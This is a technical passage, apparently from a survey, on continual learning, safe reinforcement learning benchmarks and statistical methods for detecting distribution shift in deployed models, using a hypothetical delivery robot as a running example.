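The sharpness of the task boundaries made little difference to SinglePrompt's final accuracy, which stayed between 86.8% and 88.2% when Park and colleagues varied the share of classes confined to one task from 0% to 100%. Much of the benefit came from ignoring every class missing from the current batch during each update, so that new examples cannot overwrite what the classifier has learned about those classes. Without this precaution, accuracy fell to 51.8%.

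Retaining old behavior seems to be easier than recognizing when it applies. Earlier methods kept several prompts and tried to pick the right one for each image, but picking at random worked almost as well (81.9% against 82.1%), and using a single prompt worked slightly better than either. One method chose the right prompt less than half the time, even though it received task identities during training. CN-DPM had a similar problem in 2020.

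For a robot, the most useful lesson may be that a task-free system can keep most of its network frozen. But in the image-classification test, the correct label for an image never changes between tasks, so the test favors methods that retain everything. A robot has to remember how to brake in winter while discarding its old braking distance. The test also supplies the correct label with each training image, and a misclassified image hurts no one.

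### Safety violations when the boundaries are known

Coursey and colleagues tested learning and safety together in April 2026, using three simulated robots:

- a two-legged runner that loses its front or back leg and later gets it back, with a speed limit of about 3.2 meters per second;
- a four-legged "ant" that loses either its front or its back pair of legs, with a limit of about 2.6 meters per second;
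- a robot arm that closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug.

The runner and the ant each went through eight phases of a million time steps. The arm had two million steps per task and went through its three tasks twice. For the runner and the ant, each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost. For the arm, the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees. A mug that stays on its side keeps adding to the total, so the arm's total cost is not a count of accidents.

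The comparison included eight methods, each run with five random seeds. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method with no safety term. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are safe-learning methods. CPO limits the expected cost in each update, while the other two apply a penalty for cost that increases while the agent exceeds its cost limit. PPO+EWC and experience replay are meant to prevent forgetting. Safe EWC combines both aims by subtracting five times the cost from the reward and then applying EWC. CF-EWC doesn't change the reward but gives less protection to weights that mattered in high-cost actions.

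In the table, forgetting is the reward lost when a task returns, as a share of the reward gained in learning it. The arm's figures use success rate instead of reward. Zero means no loss, and a negative value means the agent did better when the task returned.

| Method | Runner: reward | Runner: forgetting | Runner: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
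| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

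Preventing forgetting did not make the robots safe. Adding EWC to PPO lowered the runner's cost by only 13% and raised the ant's from 9,181 to 11,062. EWC preserves whatever behavior earned reward, and here that included speeding. CF-EWC, which makes unsafe behavior easier to forget, did no better. Experience replay had a low cost on the runner, mainly because the robot learned too little to run fast often. Experience replay ran out of memory on the other two robots.

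Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both running robots. Its lead was clear on the ant, where its cost was 312 and the next best method's was 801, with standard deviations below 100. On the runner, Safe EWC's standard deviation was 452, larger than its average cost, so its lead over CPO could be due to chance.

With the arm, the methods that behaved more safely completed fewer tasks. Safe EWC reduced the safety cost to about a third of CPO's but completed its tasks only 14% of the time, against 85% for CPO. CPPO-PID had an even lower cost and almost never succeeded. A delivery robot that stays at the curb also makes no unsafe crossings, so the cost means little without the success rate.

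The arm experiment also contains the best evidence that an agent can forget a safety constraint. When the task changed from the faucet to the button, CPO's costs jumped, although the rule about the mug had not changed. The costs jumped again when the button task came back later in the sequence. Inexperience could explain the first jump, since the arm had to learn a new movement around the mug, but CPO had already practiced that task before the second. Safe EWC's costs jumped on the running robots but not on the arm, where it rarely finished its task and so may have had fewer chances to hit the mug.

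When Coursey and colleagues moved Safe EWC's cost penalty from the reward to the training loss, the runner's cost rose back to 6,423. They suspect that the penalty was too weak there, but the reward, forgetting and cost all match PPO+EWC's to the last published digit, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. This would happen if the measured cost entered the loss as a constant, because a constant does not change the gradient.

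The agents knew the task boundaries, so the experiments do not measure how much harm a hidden boundary adds. Without known boundaries, the two EWC variants with safety terms would lose the signal they rely on, with the consequences described above for frost. CPO's update does not use boundaries, so hiding them might change little. The results do show that knowing the boundary is not enough for safety. Safe EWC saves weights at each boundary but never makes the robot slow down or pause, even though caution would help most during the first steps in the new conditions.

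### A protocol without boundaries or resets

Meinert and colleagues propose stricter conditions for testing learners of this kind. The system receives no task identities or boundaries and learns continuously through one uninterrupted run. A person may give it an instruction that states a goal, as long as the instruction doesn't reveal a task boundary.

The ban on resets matters for safety because a reset can rescue an agent from a bad state or undo damage it has caused. Most simulated agents are reset to a standard position after each episode. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be a technician carrying it back to the depot after every mistake. An agent can also treat the end of an episode as an unofficial signal to consolidate or switch behavior.

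Information about boundaries can enter in less obvious ways. A researcher who tunes a method's settings over a complete run, for example by choosing α to produce the right number of experts, uses knowledge of shifts that a deployed system has not yet encountered. Some methods are only partly task-free. 3RL infers the current task from recent experience when it acts, but during training it keeps separate memories for current and old tasks, so someone has to tell them apart.

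A few experiments meet all three conditions. In one, an agent forages in a simulated grid world while its rewards reverse on a schedule it never sees. The learning method, PT-DQN, adds together two estimates of each action's value. One changes slowly and captures what stays true, and the other learns fast and then fades. For the delivery robot, the slow estimate might capture how cars move, and the fast one how much grip there is this week. This fits the robot's problem better than retaining everything it learns equally, but the published tests are small and include few changes.

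The paper also introduces a test world in which an agent has to find and eat beans. A bean's color indicates its effect, but the colors change from one unmarked region to the next and change back when the agent returns. Salty beans relieve hunger immediately and cause thirst later. People can play it, but comparisons of learning agents are left for future work. None of the paper's ten desired properties is a limit on safety violations, so anyone using the protocol to judge safety would have to add one.

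### Learning without an alarm

Whether a task-free learner does less harm than a frozen model depends on how quickly someone would notice the shift. Suppose a task-free robot starts with nine extra unsafe crossings a day on a new surface and halves that rate every two days. It makes about 26 extra unsafe crossings in total as it adapts. A frozen robot stays at nine a day and reaches 26 in just under three days, so it does less harm than the task-free robot if the operator stops it after two days, but far more if detection takes ten.

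The learner's adaptation can keep its operator from noticing that the roads have changed. By the tenth day, its rate of unsafe crossings has dropped from 1% to about 0.13%, close to the normal 0.1%, so an operator who looks at the figures then may conclude that nothing has happened. In that case, nobody revises the rule about cars within 30 meters or warns the people who run other vehicles on the same streets.

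The same adaptability also lets the robot learn from bad data. With the dirty sensor, its predictions get worse for a while and then improve as it learns from the false distance readings. The method of Aljundi and colleagues would register a peak followed by a plateau, as it would after a real change of regime, and would protect the weights that encode the error. In Bayesian Gradient Descent, the mistaken weights would become harder to change with each day of consistent false readings.

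With replay, the robot keeps rehearsing bad records even after someone has wiped the sensor. After a year of good records and ten days of bad ones, a random memory of 1,000 crossings contains about 27 bad ones. The operator can delete the bad records if they carry dates. CN-DPM might have gathered the bad data in a separate expert, which would be even easier to remove. Bayesian Gradient Descent keeps no examples and no separate experts, so the operator would need a copy of the weights from before the fault to undo the bad training.

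Some task-free methods produce events that a person could watch, such as a peak in the loss or the creation of a new expert. Fresh asphalt or a dirty sensor could cause either event, and the robot should keep learning if the cause is the asphalt but stop if it is the sensor. A developer who chooses task-free learning therefore still needs a separate way to detect changes, and someone to find out what caused them before the robot has learned too much.

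## Choosing the signals to monitor

An operator who wants to detect a shift can monitor the system's inputs, its outputs, its stated uncertainty, near misses, or confirmed errors. Signals further down this list tend to arrive later and take more resources to collect, but they give better evidence about safety.

### Inputs

Inputs are available immediately and need no human judgment. A monitor can compare recent inputs, such as this week's sensor readings, with an older sample, which is enough to detect many covariate shifts. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) ran several detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 examples with a change halfway through. One detector, which trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from old ones, found a covariate shift within 1,000 examples but missed every concept shift.

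A better input detector would also have missed them if the distribution of inputs stayed the same. Suppose that a car is 30 to 60 meters away at the start of 20% of the robot's crossings, and that no car is within 60 meters at the start of the rest. Suppose also that only crossings with a car can become unsafe. The table shows the probability of each combination before and after resurfacing.

| Reading at the curb | Outcome | Old surface | New surface |
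|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 30–60 m | Unsafe | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Car at 30–60 m | Safe | 0.199 | 0.190 |
| No car within 60 m | Unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| No car within 60 m | Safe | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The risk rises tenfold, but an input monitor has no access to the outcomes, and the readings have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 on both surfaces. Anything computed from the readings therefore has the same distribution as before. Any detector that uses only the readings and raises a false alarm on 1% of days on the old surface will also raise an alarm on 1% of days on the new one.

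In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) built a monitor from inputs, model scores and uncertainty, and tested it on about 590,000 online transactions with artificial shifts. The monitor detected the covariate shifts in every monitoring window, but not the concept shift that left the inputs unchanged. Fraudsters can exploit this limit by making their purchases look like those of honest customers.

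An input alarm can also be useless even when it correctly detects a change. If the city hangs Christmas lights along the robot's route, the camera images change for weeks, but the crossings stay as safe as before. Responding to such an alarm can waste labeling effort. In Oda's experiment, retraining after a harmless covariate shift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

The size of an input shift doesn't determine whether it is harmful. Cao (2026) tested an income-prediction model trained on Californian survey data in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*. The average inputs in Washington, D.C., and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, yet the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in D.C. and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), practitioners use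 input drift as a proxy for lost accuracy because labels arrive late, even though the two are only weakly correlated.

Input monitors also raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five of them on 30 simulated days of data with no shift. The population stability index, which compares histograms and is common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, but on fewer than two days when each day had 200. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, gave very few false alarms but also detected almost none of the shifts Singh introduced.

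### Outputs and stated uncertainty

Monitoring a model's outputs takes as little time and effort as monitoring its inputs, and it doesn't pick up input changes that don't affect the model's decisions. For the robot, the operator could track how often it decides to go.

Outputs can also reveal a label shift. In the earlier pneumonia example, a model that flags every cough would flag 10.7% of patients before the outbreak and 17% during it. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) addresses how to detect such a change quickly without true labels, assuming a pure label shift. In this example, that means the share of patients who cough stays the same both among those with pneumonia and among those without it.

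Without that assumption, the same figure can mean the opposite. Suppose pneumonia stays at 1% but pollen makes 16.4% of the other patients cough instead of 10%. The model again flags 17% of patients, but a patient with a cough now has about a 5% chance of pneumonia rather than 47%. The rise in sepsis alerts in 2020 was similarly ambiguous.

A model's stated uncertainty often rises when the inputs are unfamiliar, as on the robot's first snowy day. If the model is well calibrated, so that events it predicts with 1% probability happen 1% of the time, the operator can add up its predicted risks to estimate the number of errors before anyone has checked for them. But on the new road surface, the robot still predicts an average risk of 0.1%, so the operator estimates one unsafe crossing a day when there are really ten. Solozobov warns that such estimates typically make a model look better than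 it is after a concept shift.

Disagreement between several models is another measure of uncertainty. Solozobov rated it as moderately useful against concept shift but did not test it. If nobody has updated the models since the shift, their disagreement depends only on the inputs, so it cannot reveal a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The same is true of a frozen model's outputs and uncertainty estimates.

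Judging each input separately is fast but unreliable. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on one collection of aerial images and applied it to another, where its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Scoring an image for unfamiliarity took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds. But given one image from each collection, the scores ranked the new one as less familiar only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests on groups of 16 to 64 images generally worked better, but they can't run until the group is full, and the robot needs about an hour and a half to make 64 crossings.

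### Near misses and confirmed errors

Near misses and confirmed errors depend on how a crossing went, so they can reveal the new road surface. A near miss might be a crossing that ends with a car less than two seconds away. The robot can record one as soon as it leaves the lane. Evidence also accumulates faster because near misses are more common than unsafe crossings. Measurements of how the robot brakes have similar advantages.

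Keeping the near-miss count tied to real danger is difficult. The dirty range sensor from the earlier example would make the robot record near misses that never happened, and the opposite fault would hide real ones. A second, independent sensor would help.

Complaints and requests for help also reflect outcomes, but Solozobov estimates that they lag by days to weeks. Seasons, staffing and company policy can affect them too.

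A confirmed error is one that a person has identified, for example by watching a video of the crossing. Confirmed errors can reveal any kind of harmful shift, meaning one that raises the risk above a stated limit, and harmless shifts do not affect them. However, at two minutes per video, checking 1,000 crossings for each day of operation takes 33 hours of work. In other fields, the main problem is delay. Card fraud is often discovered only when customers report it days or weeks later, and medical outcomes can take months or years.

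Oda measured how much late labels delay detection. The method detected a concept shift after 1,300 examples with immediate labels, after 2,300 when labels came 1,000 examples late, and after 3,300 when they came 2,000 late. The wait for labels adds directly to the detection delay. If the robot's reviewers are a week behind, that wait alone allows 63 extra unsafe crossings.

A rise in errors does not identify its cause, but combining labels with inputs can. Let Z indicate whether an example comes from an old reference sample or from recent data. Oda's monitor uses the identity

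I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the other variables reveal about Z. The term I(Z; X) is positive if the inputs have changed. The term I(Z; Y | X) is zero if the relation between inputs and labels is the same, however much the inputs have moved. To estimate both, the monitor trains two classifiers to guess which period an example comes from, one using the inputs alone and the other using inputs and labels. If the labels improve the guess, the relation has changed.

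In 40 runs on artificial streams, the monitor made no false alarms and missed no shifts. It identified the type of shift correctly each time, after 500 to 1,650 examples. The robot would probably need many more examples, because unsafe crossings are much rarer than the errors in those streams. When old and recent inputs barely overlap, the method cannot judge the relation and reports the two periods as incomparable.

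### Testing only for harmful shifts

Risk monitoring tests whether the risk has risen, regardless of whether the data have changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, define risk as the expected value of a bounded loss. For the robot, the loss could be 1 for an unsafe crossing and 0 for a safe one. The operator chooses a tolerated increase, ε, and the test then has three steps:

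1. Use labeled data from the old regime to compute an upper bound U on the old risk.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound Lₜ on the average risk since monitoring began.
3. Raise an alarm if Lₜ > U + ε.

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one check at a sample size chosen in advance, so checking it repeatedly produces too many false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds for Lₜ that hold simultaneously at all times, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level δ. The method assumes independent observations but makes no assumption about the type of shift. It requires true labels, although they can arrive late.

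One test used a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits and checked whether distorting the images increased its error by 10%. Blurring the digits and drawing zigzags over them visibly changed the images, but the only consistently harmful distortion was moving the digits off-center, which arguably looks the mildest to a person.

The test averages the risk since monitoring began, so a long safe period can hide a recent rise, as with the yearly limit in the earlier example. The operator therefore has to restart the test regularly. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm as soon as any test does.

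Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the risk at any moment exceeds a fixed limit τ. Their test works like a series of bets against the claim that the system is safe. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and each new label multiplies the total by

1 + λ(z − τ),

where z is the loss and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 4 and a limit of 0.2%, an unsafe crossing multiplies the money by about 5 and a safe one by 0.992. As long as the risk stays within the limit, no strategy can be expected to make a profit, so the test raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/δ. This version requires a label after every decision.

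### Estimating errors from few labels or none

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted risk monitoring to systems that receive no new labels. They train a second model to estimate the size of the first model's error from the inputs. In their main tests, these estimates explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors, so the method uses them only to flag predictions that are likely to be badly wrong. Using old labeled data, it chooses the threshold that catches the most large errors while keeping mistaken flags below 20% of all flags. After deployment, it counts the flags, subtracts the old rate of mistaken flags and tests whether the remainder has risen.

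The false-alarm guarantee holds only if mistaken flags do not make up a larger share of all predictions after deployment. In the experiments, this condition held about half the time, and when it failed, the excess was often less than 0.01. An excess of 0.01 is small for a model that often makes mistakes, but it equals the robot's entire risk on the new surface.

Amoukou and colleagues created shifts in four datasets by removing most examples of a subgroup from the training data and gradually bringing them back. Their detector found 83% of the shifts that the same test would have found with true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average estimated error instead found 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. They also applied income models trained on US census data from one state to other states and later years. There, only 1.9% of the detector's alarms were false, but it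 found only 48% of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. And because the estimates depend only on the inputs, the method cannot detect the robot's new road surface if the curb readings stay the same.

Prediction-powered risk monitoring uses a few true labels to correct many predicted ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the risk as

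predicted risk on unlabeled cases + (true risk − predicted risk) on labeled cases.

Suppose software reviews videos of 15,000 crossings and marks 2.3% as unsafe. A person checks another 1,000, of which the software marks 2.0% and the person 1.1%. The software overestimates the risk by 0.9 percentage points on the checked crossings, so the corrected estimate is 1.4%. (The full method also adjusts how much weight the predicted labels get.)

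The estimate is right on average even if the software predicts poorly, because better predictions only reduce the noise. Unlike the method of Amoukou and colleagues, this one can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. But the labeled cases must come from the same distribution as the unlabeled ones, so the correction will be wrong if reviewers choose the crossings that look most dangerous.

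Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 unlabeled cases at each time step:

| Task | Step at which risk passes the limit | Alarm with true and predicted labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
| Language model answering harder questions | 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

A method without true labels raised no alarm on the image task. In the language-model task, using GPT-4.1 to predict the labels brought the alarm forward to about step 450, but most of the delay remained.

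At the same ratio, the robot's reviewers would check about 62 crossings a day, which takes two hours. On the new surface, they would find an unsafe crossing about every 1.6 days.

### Using inputs to decide when to label

An input alarm can prompt the operator to collect more labels, although it cannot show that a shift is harmful. Cao's method, from November 2026, normally collects few labels but switches to labeling every decision when the inputs appear to have shifted. It raises an alarm only if those labels show that the risk has passed the limit.

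If every decision has a label, detecting a rise in risk from below the limit τ to r takes roughly log(A)/h observations. A sets how rare false alarms must be, and

h = r · log(r/τ) + (1 − r) · log((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

measures how much evidence each label gives on average. For the robot, with r = 1%, τ = 0.2% and an average run length (the average number of crossings before a false alarm) of one million, this comes to about 1,700 crossings, or less than two days.

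Now suppose the operator can label only a small share b of decisions in normal conditions, and uses only past labels to decide when to label. Cao proved that, when b is on the order of 1/log(A), the worst-case delay is at least about log(A)/h + 1/b, because the system may have to wait for its next label before it has any evidence. With b = 1%, the wait adds 100 crossings. Monitoring the inputs can remove this wait if the harmful shift also changes them. Cao proved this for inputs that follow a bell curve.

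The practical benefit can be much larger. If the operator keeps labeling only 1% of crossings after the shift, collecting the same evidence takes about 170 days. Cao compared the input trigger with more adaptive label-only rules on the income model. With a labeling budget of 1%, the input trigger detected harmful shifts after about 1,100 to 2,000 decisions on average. The fastest label-only rule took about 3.5 times as long with that budget and 12 to 13 times as long with a budget of 0.2%.

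When Cao changed the outcomes but not the inputs, the input trigger with a 1% budget failed to detect the change within 200,000 decisions in 153 of 500 runs. A label-only rule detected it every time, after 4,906 decisions on average. A hybrid of the two also detected it every time but took 9,614, because it splits its budget between them.

Harmless shifts also create labeling work. In D.C., where the model's error had fallen, the input trigger requested more than 99.7% of the labels. Cao sets the budget for normal conditions, and nothing limits labeling after a shift. The robot's Christmas lights could therefore give the operator 33 hours of review a day until someone resets the trigger.

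### Which signals reveal which shifts

The table assumes a frozen model. "If harmful" means the signal responds only when the shift makes errors or near misses more common.

| Signal | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift with unchanged inputs | When it arrives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes, even if harmless | Often, but not identified as such | No | At once | Useless alarms |
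| Outputs | If the outputs change | Yes, if inputs for each label stay the same | No | At once | Ambiguous alarms |
| Stated uncertainty | If the model becomes less certain | Weakly | No | At once | Checking calibration |
| Estimated errors | Some harmful shifts | Some harmful shifts | No | At once | Old labels to train the estimator |
| Near misses | If harmful | If harmful | If harmful | Right after the action | Reliable measurement |
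| Confirmed errors | If harmful | If harmful | If harmful | Hours to years later | Reviewers' time |
| Predicted labels corrected by true ones | If harmful | If harmful | If harmful | When the true labels arrive | A steady random sample of true labels |

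## Setting the alarm threshold

Near misses and confirmed errors can reveal that the road surface has changed, but the operator still has to decide how many should trigger an alarm. On the old surface, the robot makes one unsafe crossing a day on average, and chance alone produces two or more on about a quarter of days. An alarm set at two a day would therefore keep stopping the robot when the surface hasn't changed. With a threshold of twenty a day, a tenfold rise in risk would probably go undetected for months.

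### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule for factory inspection that accumulates evidence from one observation to the next. The building block is the log-likelihood ratio of an observation x,

ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)),

where f₀(x) and f₁(x) are its probabilities under the old and new regimes, and the logarithm is natural. The ratio is positive when the new regime explains x better. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, build the rule on a simple fact: the average of ℓ is negative before the change and positive after it. A running total of ℓ therefore falls until the change point and then starts to rise, so the evidence for a change is the height of the total above its lowest past value. That height, W, is easy to compute:

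1. Start with W₀ = 0.
2. After each observation, set Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)).
3. Raise an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold b.

For the robot, an unsafe crossing adds log(0.01/0.001), or 2.30, to W. A safe one adds log(0.99/0.999), or −0.009, so it takes about 254 safe crossings to cancel an unsafe one. On the old surface, unsafe crossings are typically 1,000 apart, and W is usually back at zero before the next. On the new surface, they come about every 100 crossings, and W climbs. With a threshold of 13.8 and an unsafe crossing exactly every hundredth time, W is 2.3 after the first unsafe crossing, 7.9 after the fifth and 13.6 after the ninth, and the tenth sets off the alarm.

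The reset at zero keeps a long safe record from offsetting new evidence of danger. Without it, a year on the old surface would take the total down to about −2,460. After resurfacing, the total would then need about 175,000 crossings, or nearly six months, to get back to zero.

### Lorden's bound

A lower threshold shortens the detection delay but also the average run length. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how good the compromise can be. The delay in this result is a worst case, over every possible change point and over the least helpful data before it. For CUSUM, the least helpful data are those that leave W at zero when the change comes. Among all detectors with a given average run length (ARL), the smallest achievable worst-case delay is roughly

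log(ARL) / D(f₁‖f₀).

D(f₁‖f₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, which is the average of ℓ(x) in the new regime. CUSUM with a threshold of log(ARL) achieves this delay as false alarms become very rare. The formula divides the distance W has to climb, log(ARL), by its average climb per observation, D. Later work proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion if both distributions are known.

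For the robot,

D = 0.01 · log(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0141.

Swapping the order of the two distributions would give 0.0067 and double the estimated delay. If the operator accepts one false alarm per million crossings, detection takes log(1,000,000)/0.0141, or about 980 crossings, and about 10 of those are unsafe. The earlier figure of 1,700 crossings came from testing whether the risk had passed the 0.2% limit, which is harder to establish than a rise from the normal 0.1%.

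| What the detector counts | Rate before and after | D per count | Average run length | Crossings until alarm | Unsafe crossings by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe crossings | 0.1% → 1% | 0.0141 | 1,000,000 | 980 | 10 |
| Unsafe crossings | 0.1% → 1% | 0.0141 | 30,000 | 730 | 7 |
| Unsafe crossings, one in twenty labeled | 0.1% → 1% | 0.0141 | 1,000,000 labeled | 19,600 | 196 |
| Near misses | 1% → 10% | 0.144 | 1,000,000 | 96 | 1 |
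| Near misses that only double | 1% → 2% | 0.0039 | 1,000,000 | 3,530 | 35 |

The threshold has surprisingly little effect on detection delay. Moving from one false alarm per million crossings to one per 30,000 shortens the delay by only about 250 crossings per shift, which avoids about 2.2 extra unsafe crossings. It also raises the number of false alarms from one every 2.7 years to about 12 a year. That could still be worthwhile if a false alarm takes an hour to inspect, but staff who respond to one every month may stop taking alarms seriously. The delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 160 crossings to the delay.

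Changing the signal makes a far bigger difference. When labels are scarce, the same 980 labels take about 20 days to collect, and 196 unsafe crossings happen during that time. This assumes one false alarm per million *labeled* crossings, or one in 55 years. Allowing one per million crossings of any kind reduces the number of unsafe crossings to about 154. Counting near misses instead triggers the alarm in a little over two hours, after about one unsafe crossing, but only if near misses rise by the same factor as unsafe crossings. If resurfacing only doubles the near misses, counting them is slower than counting unsafe crossings directly.

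These figures are approximate because they ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last unsafe crossing carries W past the threshold, which can add up to about 160 crossings to the average delay. Individual delays also typically differ from the 980 average by about 500 crossings. A threshold of log(ARL) guarantees *at least* the chosen average run length, and for events this rare the true average is far longer. An operator who sets the threshold by simulation could therefore lower it to about 8, still average roughly a million crossings between false alarms, and detect the shift after about 600 crossings. These figures apply only if the robot keeps crossing as before, because becoming more cautious would change the evidence it collects.

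### When the new risk is unknown

CUSUM requires the operator to specify the new risk before anyone has seen it. Suppose the operator sets the detector for a rise to 1%, but the true rise is to 0.3%, which is three times the normal rate and above the operator's limit. W still falls, as it does at the normal rate, by an average of 0.002 per crossing. The alarm will sound only after a chance cluster of unsafe crossings, which may take a month or more. W climbs steadily only if the risk exceeds about 0.39%.

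*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) shows the same weakness in simulations of yes-or-no events. A CUSUM did substantially worse than a method that estimates the event rates from the data when the rates it assumed before and after the change were both 0.1 too high. For example, a CUSUM built to detect a change from 0.4 to 0.7 was tested on a change from 0.3 to 0.6.

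Testing by betting, the principle behind the risk monitor of Timans and colleagues, is one way to avoid the guess. But a single bettor has the same problem as a CUSUM without the reset. A bettor who kept betting at a fixed rate through a safe year would have almost no money left when the shift came.

The remedy is to let a new bettor join at every observation with one unit of money. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define an e-detector as a nonnegative quantity M for which

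E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

whenever nothing has changed, for every rule τ that decides when to stop using only the data so far. Adding up the money of all the bettors gives one e-detector, called the Shiryaev–Roberts form, and taking the richest bettor's money gives another, the CUSUM form.

An alarm threshold of 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α crossings before a false alarm, whatever the bettors' strategies. By crossing τ, exactly τ units have entered the game, and if no shift has occurred, the bettors cannot expect to hold more than that in total. If the alarm goes off when they hold a million units, for example, at least a million crossings must have passed on average.

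An average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the operator could divide the money equally among three bettors, who expect the risk to rise to 0.3%, 1% and 3%. If it rises to 1%, the bettor who expected this starts with only a third of the money, which delays the alarm by log(3)/0.0141, or about 78 crossings. If it rises to 0.3%, the alarm comes after about 11,500 crossings, about 34 of them unsafe. That is slow, but the alarm no longer depends on an unlucky cluster of unsafe crossings.

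The method also needs fewer assumptions about the data. Shin and colleagues tested it on the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins in basketball games from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and set the average run length to 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons. The alarm went off during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The observations also don't have to be independent. For the robot's unsafe crossings, the method requires that the risk, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds the assumed normal rate, but a week of rain could push it above that rate.

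### When the old distribution is unknown too

A single probability describes a yes-or-no event under the old regime. Other measurements are harder to describe in advance, such as the gap between the time the robot leaves the lane and the time the next car passes. A conformal test martingale doesn't need such a description because it uses ranks. It ranks each new gap among all the gaps so far and scales the rank to lie between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, whatever the distribution of the gaps. On the new road surface, short gaps become more common, so low ranks do too, and a bettor who backs low ranks makes money.

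When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a harmful label shift that was already present at the first observation, the martingales didn't grow at all, because there was no data from before the shift to compare with. When the shift came shortly after deployment, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of runs, even though it cut accuracy by more than 10%. Ranks also respond to harmless changes, a weakness they share with input monitoring.

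Average run length, the mean time until a false alarm, allows a false alarm to happen eventually and can hide early ones. A detector that raises a false alarm on the first morning half the time, and otherwise runs for two million crossings before raising one, still averages about a million. A stricter criterion limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm to some level α.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) proved in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the standard conformal methods can be very slow to detect a change under either kind of false-alarm limit. If the limit is on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. If the limit is a required average run length, the delay can grow with the square root of that length rather than its logarithm. For an average run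 length of a million observations, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 13.8.

The new method restarts the betting at every observation and learns how to score the data as it goes. In the limit, it matches Lorden's formula, including the constant, without being given the old or new distribution. The probability of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/ARL, so the robot has at most a 3% chance of one in the first 30 days. The optimality result applies to changes that come late, because the method first needs enough data from before the change to learn what is normal.

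### Contaminated references and late shifts

Ranking each observation among all earlier ones creates another problem. After a shift, new observations join the reference, so later ones look less unusual. If the road changes after 1,000 crossings, then 1,000 crossings later half of the reference comes from the new surface. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out that the problem is worst for early shifts. If the road changed after a year instead, the next 1,000 crossings would make up less than 0.3% of the reference.

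The obvious cure is to keep the reference fixed. But comparing every new observation with the same sample makes the ranks depend on one another, because any peculiarity of the sample affects them all. Kuang and Xia worked out exactly how. With n reference values there are n + 1 possible ranks, and if nothing has changed, the next observation, number t, takes rank j with probability

(1 + number of earlier observations at rank j) / (n + t).

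Suppose the reference sample contains 100 gaps, and 10 of the first 100 new gaps are shorter than all of them. The probability that the next new gap is also shorter than every reference gap is then 11/201, or about 5.5%, whereas a naive calculation would give 1%. The reference sample may have happened to contain no very short gaps, and a bettor who has to beat the corrected odds cannot profit from such an unrepresentative sample.

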